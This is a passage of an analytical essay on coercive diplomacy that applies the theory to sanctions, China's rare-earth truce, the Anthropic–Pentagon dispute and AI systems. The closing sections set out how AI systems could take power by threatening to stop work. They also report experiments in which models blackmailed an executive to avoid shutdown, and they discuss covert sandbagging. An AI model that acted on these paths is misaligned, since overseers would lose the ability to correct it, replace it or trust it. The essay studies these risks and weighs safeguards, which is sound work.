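Iran is the better test, because it accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death. By then the Obama administration had separated the nuclear demands and sanctions from those concerning missiles and foreign policy. Congress had passed a law defining its own role in sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against attacking on its own. Breaking a promise to one target evidently does not discredit every later promise, although the coercer may have to work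 harder to be believed. In 2018 the Trump administration broke the promise made to Iran by restoring the sanctions that the deal had lifted.

Pauly's cases do not fully separate the effect of assurances from the effect of a smaller demand. When a coercer stops insisting on a new regime, the target can more easily believe that the remaining demand is final, but the coercer is also asking for much less. Pauly acknowledges that the smaller demand explains some of the outcomes.

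### When the coercer keeps the switch

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, is a crude service-denial threat. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, by hackers linked to North Korea, hit about 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week only about 300 had paid, little more than 0.1 percent. Pauly attributes this to the lack of any assurance that payment would bring the files back, and the hackers did make little effort to restore them. Some victims surely had backups or never worked out how to pay, but the demand was small and the damage was already done, so the low rate is hard to explain without distrust.

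A supplier that threatens to stop service over an unpaid bill has a much easier task, because payment removes the reason for the threat and the supplier then wants to keep the customer. Turkey's 2016 threat to send refugees on to the European Union worked in a similar way. The EU paid to house and feed the refugees in Turkey, which made Turkey less likely to carry out the threat.

The dispute over the data center is harder to settle. After the government returns the building, the operator can stop payments as easily as before. The operator may even be in a stronger position, because the government has given up machines it could have used to build its own system. Japan's leaders similarly worried in 1941 that concessions would lead to further demands, and on Pauly's reading, which follows the political scientist Dale Copeland, the talks with Washington confirmed this. Japanese concessions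 that August brought two new American conditions within a week, and the last round ended in November with ten more demands.

Suppose the government raises its estimate of q, the chance of further demands, from 0.3 to 0.8. The table shows the result and some ways of dealing with it.

| Government's position | Cost of complying | Expected loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, q = 0.3 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 50 | Yields |
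| q = 0.8 | 30 + 32 = 62 | 50 | Resists |
| q = 0.8, with an inducement of 15 | 62 − 15 = 47 | 50 | Yields |
| q = 0.8, with an inducement of 15 that has a 70% chance of arriving | 62 − 10.5 = 51.5 | 50 | Resists |
| q = 0.8, with ten days' protection from any later cutoff | 30 + 16 = 46 | 55 | Yields |

The inducement outweighs the government's fear without reducing it. The government still expects more demands, so it will probably take the 15 and start building a backup system. It must also be more than 80 percent sure of receiving the inducement, which is hard when it distrusts the operator about everything else. Cash in advance would work better than a discount on future fees, which the operator could cancel. The operator would also be paying a government to return stolen property, which might encourage other governments to steal. The Bush administration objected to rewarding Iraq for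 the same reason.

The operator could give up less by making its assurance more believable. The most convincing way is to give the government control of the payment system once it has returned the building. This would bring q and r close to zero, but the operator would be giving up its whole business in the country to recover one data center. The handover would also have to come after the building's return, because an operator that hands over the system first has nothing left to threaten.

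Alternatively, a third party acceptable to both sides could keep a copy of the software and the access keys, with instructions to restore service if the operator stops it without a permitted reason. The copy would need constant updating, and the custodian would need engineers who could run it. The custodian would also have to be somewhere that neither side could easily put pressure on it. If it used the operator's own servers, the operator could still shut them down, and the government would be protected only against legal action by the operator.

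Contracts are simpler, but slow to enforce. A court might take two years to award damages for a cutoff that did its harm in three weeks. A deposit that the operator forfeits automatically would be a stronger promise, as long as both sides trusted whoever decided whether a breach had occurred. A contract also needs a party that a court can hold to it, which an AI system acting on its own might not be.

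The last row of the table shows a compromise in which the operator installs software on the government's machines that can keep payments running for ten days without the operator's help. Like ten days of reserves, this would halve the damage from a later cutoff, from 100 to 50. The example assumes the operator could then extract only half as much in any later dispute, so F falls from 40 to 20. The expected loss avoided rises to 60 − 5 = 55, because a cutoff after compliance would also do half the damage. The operator has to install the software as the government complies, because installing it earlier would weaken the present threat too.

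None of these remedies helps if the coercer can no longer stop the threat from being carried out, which is the danger of a shutdown set to run automatically. In May 1940 the German commander outside Rotterdam prepared an air raid to make the city surrender. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the attack reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

### Private threats and quiet compliance

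An operator can threaten a government in a private letter. If the government returns the data center the following week, ministers can attribute the decision to a legal review. Suppose that 10 of the 30 units in D are humiliation that only a public threat would cause. Secrecy then lowers the cost of complying from 42 to 32 at the baseline. When q is 0.8, it lowers the cost from 62 to 52, and the government still resists. Secrecy therefore helps more when a government is mainly worried about embarrassment than when it is mainly afraid of what comes next.

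Secrecy may add to that fear. A secret promise has no witnesses, and a target that complains about a breach has to admit that it gave in. Khrushchev was in an unusually good position, since revealing the missile trade would have embarrassed Kennedy at least as much as himself. An operator that always settles in private also cannot build a public reputation for restraint, because later targets never learn that it kept its word.

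A private threat may also be less believable, since the operator can drop it without anyone noticing. It may not stay private, either. The American threat to Ukraine over refinery attacks reached the press, and any Ukrainian concession would then have looked like surrender. A cutoff ends the secrecy at once because the people who use the service notice, so any quiet compliance will usually come before the service stops.

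### China's rare-earth controls, 2025–26

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and refines more than 90 percent of them. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began to require export licenses for seven of these metals. Shortly before October 9, the United States extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced much wider controls, which added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff.

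Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, before most of them had taken effect, and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, suspended its new ownership rule for a year and dropped the threatened tariff. Both sides suspended special fees on each other's ships.

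Each government could present the truce as it liked. The White House called it a massive victory and said China would in effect remove controls going back to 2023. China's Commerce Ministry listed the steps both sides would take and described China's steps as a suspension. Suspension let both governments avoid repealing measures they had defended as necessary for national security, so neither had to admit that it had been coerced.

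For the same reason, the truce was a poor assurance. China could restore its controls, and the United States its ownership rule, by letting the suspensions expire. China's suspension did not cover its April 2025 licensing requirement, which is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The requirement covers dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strongest magnets in electric cars and missiles. American buyers therefore still depended on Chinese officials for individual licenses during the truce.

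The year-long suspension neared its end in November 2026 without a lasting settlement. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November, a day before the deadline, China's Commerce Ministry extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, in a short statement without further details. China also continued to suspend a 24 percent tariff on American goods, port fees, and measures against 27 American companies, but it kept a 10 percent tariff.

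Beijing said it was carrying out what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington in September. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that month that a two-month extension would give the two sides more time to see what they could achieve. It also reports that American courts had struck down many of Trump's tariffs, that Washington had repeatedly said it would replace them under another law, and that China warned it would adjust its own tariffs in response. China's complaint closely fits Pauly's account of the assurance dilemma, because Beijing gains less from a concession if the tariffs it was meant to end can return under another law.

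China had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and on 24 November it extended that suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The ban on exports for American military use stayed in place.

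Two-month extensions are a weak promise to anyone deciding where to build a magnet factory, and they give American buyers a strong reason to look for other suppliers. Their one advantage over the bargain in the running example is that each side has some protection against new demands from the other, because the United States can bring back its own restrictions if China brings back its controls. A small country that depends on a single payment operator may have nothing comparable to withhold.

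Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. A package of reciprocal tariff cuts was also unfinished. The two leaders are due to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the suspension of the October controls runs out.

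## Governments, companies and AI systems as coercers

Trump and Xi could trade suspensions of their export controls because each could tell his officials what to enforce. Every coercer needs some of that control so that it can act if the target refuses, hold back if the target complies, and keep its own people from contradicting the bargain in the meantime. George and Simons therefore include strong leadership, domestic support and international support among the conditions that favor success.

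### Leadership and support

They describe strong leadership as largely the ability to keep a policy limited. They consider Kennedy's control over the movement and use of American forces critical to the outcome in Cuba. They contrast Roosevelt's loose handling of the oil embargo with Truman's insistence, a decade later, that his subordinates follow his policy on Korea.

Support at home affects what a coercer can offer as well as what it can threaten. Johnson kept his demand on North Vietnam unchanged in 1965, partly because he feared that the political reaction to scaling it back would damage his domestic program, the Great Society. Kennedy had more room to bargain over Laos because Congress tends to give a new president a few months of goodwill. George and Simons compare this room to capital, which a leader can spend on one crisis or save for something else.

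Support does not guarantee success. Bush had broad support in 1990–91 and still had to fight. Reagan's pressure on Nicaragua drew almost universal condemnation abroad, yet it partly prompted Central American leaders to mediate. Support is also hard to separate from the merits of the demand. George and Simons observe that responding to an open violation of a border gives a coercer legitimacy, which attracts allies and isolates the target. An operator could make a similar appeal if a government had seized its data center, but not if it were demanding a power station it had never owned.

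### Why coalitions coerce less easily

George and Simons expect coercive diplomacy to be harder for a coalition than for a single government. Allies bring more resources and international pressure, but their unity and sense of purpose may be fragile. In the Laos crisis, France and Britain resisted the threat of military intervention, which made the regional alliance, SEATO, less useful to Kennedy. In 1986 European allies declined to join even economic sanctions against Libya, which contributed to Reagan's decision to increase military pressure without them. In early 1993 the Clinton administration felt able to act over Bosnia only with its allies, who objected to stronger measures.

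George and Simons call the Gulf coalition a partial exception because it held together. But Bush moved from economic sanctions to the threat of war partly because he doubted the coalition would last. His choice suggests that cutoffs are especially vulnerable to defection, since a few willing members can fight on behalf of the rest, but a cutoff fails as soon as one member with enough spare capacity resumes supply.

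Suppose several operators serve the country in the running example, and any one of them could carry all its payments. A cutoff then works only if they all maintain it. If each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance of an effective cutoff is 0.73 with three operators, 0.53 with six and 0.48 with seven. The government yields only if that chance is above 0.52, so a threat from seven operators would fail, even though any one of them would have succeeded as the sole supplier.

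### What a government can order and a company can refuse

A government that threatens to stop a service often has to act through the company that runs it. It may be able to order that company to keep serving a customer as well as to stop. Such orders reduce customers' trust in suppliers. After the American order of June 2026, foreign customers had reason to worry about any supplier under American law, including those that had never cut anyone off.

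A company can decide quickly because it doesn't need the agreement of allies or a legislature. Instead of domestic support, it needs the support of its customers, employees and investors, who can leave. More importantly, a company is subject to a state that can punish it, seize its property or buy from a rival. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how much that power matters even though the company had not threatened to cut anyone off.

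### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms.

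Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was limiting what it would sell and offering an orderly exit, so its refusal was not a threat to cut off service.

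Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by contrast, accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth said it wanted a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, later said that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. That arrangement could have given the company some power over an operation in progress.

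The government made the explicit threat. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. This was a complete ultimatum, but the two possible punishments conflicted, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as indispensable in the second.

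Amodei refused on 26 February. "These threats do not change our position," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026). The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. A letter dated 3 March made the label formal.

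Congress wrote the law behind that letter to keep adversaries from sabotaging or subverting national security systems. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said applying the label to an American company would be unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

The government had firm leadership in one sense, since several agencies began to drop Claude within hours, but it was much less consistent about what it wanted. Hegseth's letter was dated 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The government's lawyers also described a far smaller punishment than the one Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges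 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that the label did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The ultimatum may also have lacked an assurance that complying would spare Anthropic. The government argued in court that the company could secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. If she was right, Anthropic had little to gain by complying. But Michael's email suggests that at least one senior official still wanted a deal and thought it would settle the matter.

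Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not do this. Once the Pentagon or its contractors have installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the company's limits on use are purely contractual.

Anthropic did control what it would supply next. Judge Gregory Katsas, hearing a related case in Washington, said that AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The loss from a refusal to supply new models would start near zero and grow as the old ones fell behind, giving the customer time to find a replacement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified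 network takes minutes, although retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

The company had far more to lose. It told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

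The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. It has so far won one and lost the other. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the label under the other law, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

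The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court probably will, because it has reversed panel decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

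The ultimatum failed to change Anthropic's terms by the deadline, but it may have worked better as a warning to other suppliers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government treated Anthropic this way after the company had declined two uses and offered to help with the transition. A company that threatened to shut down a service its own government relied on could expect harsher treatment.

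### From dependence to takeover

An AI system has no territory or citizens, and its operator can normally replace it. To take power by force, AI systems would have to overcome people who control armies, police and the electricity supply. Dependence might make a takeover possible with much less capability. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions hand essential functions to AI systems because the systems perform them better or more cheaply.
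2. People lose the staff, skills and equipment to perform those functions themselves.
3. Enough of the AI systems share aims, and can act together.
4. By threatening to stop work, the systems can win concessions, and eventually control, without using force.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever seeks power or makes a threat. Workers whom nobody needs would also be unable to coerce anyone by striking, which air traffic controllers tried without success in 1981.

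Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar path, in which people transfer authority to AI, lose the ability to direct events, and then lose any realistic way to regain it. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. They accept that resources or continued operation might be useful to some AI systems whatever their goals, but they reject the idea that every capable system must seek power.

The handover of functions to AI is already under way, but depending on AI in general is different from depending on one model. Federal agencies were able to stop using Claude within days partly because they had other models. They did not always know what they were giving up. On 2 March, after announcing that it would disable Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency can fairly easily replace a single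 model that threatens to stop work. The argument for a takeover therefore holds only if the alternatives would also refuse or switching would take too long.

People can also keep the means to do without AI. A fallback need not match the normal service, as the 1981 strike showed. This answers the second premise if someone pays to maintain the fallback through years of disuse. Organizations may not do so, because competition rewards those that delegate more and keep fewer people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. A law requiring organizations to maintain and practice a manual procedure would remove some of that pressure, at least within one country.

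The most doubtful premise is that AI systems could act together. Models from rival developers, with different training and instructions, resemble a coalition. A strike by all of them would have the same weakness as a cutoff by seven payment operators. The threat would fail if one model kept working and had enough computing capacity.

Copies of a single model may be more likely to act together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a large collection of capable AI agents to a skilled workforce. If all seven payment operators used the same model, and it behaved the same way everywhere, the chance of an effective cutoff would be 0.9 instead of 0.48. But copies doing different jobs with different information may not reach the same decision. A refusal by all of them at once would also show the operators which model to replace. Using several unrelated models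 is therefore a safeguard, provided that an organization with three vendors isn't buying the same underlying model from all of them.

To win concessions, an AI system must not only be able to stop work but also make its demand known, which alerts its operators to the problem. A model that people trust with a payment system would risk losing that trust, and its position, with its first threat. Its operators could retrain it, restrict it or move its work to something else.

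A government could also threaten to sabotage an AI system that threatened it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can already deter one another from dangerous AI projects this way, with threats ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. But destroying the data center that runs a country's payments would cause the loss the government was trying to avoid, so the threat is credible only if the government has a substitute ready or finds the system's demand intolerable.

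The chance of success also depends on what the system demands. If it demands only to be left running, it is practicing deterrence, and its target can comply by doing nothing. Demanding control of a ministry would be attempted blackmail in George's sense, and the target would have strong reason to resist. The smaller demand is therefore more likely to succeed, but it may also be more dangerous than it looks, because a target that complies gives up replacing the system, the remedy that most objections to the argument rely on.

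Suppose the AI system running payments demands that the government postpone replacing it for a year, and that the delay itself would mean a loss of 10 for the government. The usual doubts about further demands add an expected loss of 12, so complying means an expected loss of 10 + 12 = 22. The government yields, because this is well below the expected loss of 50 that complying would avoid. But a year's delay may leave it with fewer people who can run payments without the system. If it now puts the probability of further demands at 0.8 and the loss from them at 60, complying means an expected loss of 10 + 48 = 58, and it resists. A demand to close a rival payment network carries the same danger.

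### Promises that have to survive retraining

A government willing to bargain with an AI system would still need to know who would keep the system's side of the agreement. States have a similar problem, since a new administration may abandon its predecessor's promises, but treaties, courts and the state's interest in its reputation provide some continuity. A company remains bound by its contracts when it changes its chief executive.

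A new version of a model has no such tie to the old one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The new model might have no record of the promise and no inclination to keep it. Retraining could also change the existing model's inclinations, intentionally or not.

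Suppose a new version takes over every three months and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking the promise. The chance that all four versions in a year keep it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The chance of a cutoff after compliance, r, is then about 0.19, just above the 0.18 at which the government in the running example stops yielding. Testing each new version before it takes over could lower that risk, but only if the tests show how the model would behave when it had real power over the service.

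An assurance could outlast every version of the model only if it rested on something outside it. A custodian could hold the access keys, or people could keep a fallback that worked without the model. Either arrangement would protect the government from changes in later versions, but it would also remove most of the system's power to threaten, so a system that relied on that power would have little reason to agree.

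Promises to an AI system are also uncertain. A developer could agree not to retrain a model and then do it anyway, and the retrained model might not object. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. This assurance is limited, since preserving a model doesn't require keeping it running.

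### What models have done in experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known evidence that models will make threats. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

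The researchers called this blackmail. In George's terms it was closer to deterrence, because the models were trying to prevent a shutdown that had not yet happened. They threatened to expose a person and had no essential service to withhold.

The scenario was also highly artificial. The researchers put the damaging information directly in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use. Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes the overall rate hard to interpret. Models may behave worse when they think the consequences are real, or the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

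In later tests, the rate depended heavily on the model's alternatives. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) repeated the scenario with ten models, which made the threat in 39 percent of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1 percent when a model could refer its concern to an outside reviewer and was guaranteed a pause during the review. For a human target, this arrangement would be called a credible assurance.

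Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had made the threat in its version of the test. This is an improvement, but the scenario was well known by then, and newer models may recognize it more easily. None of these experiments measured whether a person would have given in. They show that some models would threaten someone under pressure, but provide little evidence about whether an AI system could coerce a government.

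A model could also quietly do worse work than it is capable of, without making any demand. This would not be coercion, because people cannot make a concession to end a slowdown unless they know that it is happening and what concession would end it. Secrecy could still make the slowdown more effective as obstruction, since an organization that prepares only for an AI system to announce a strike could overlook it.
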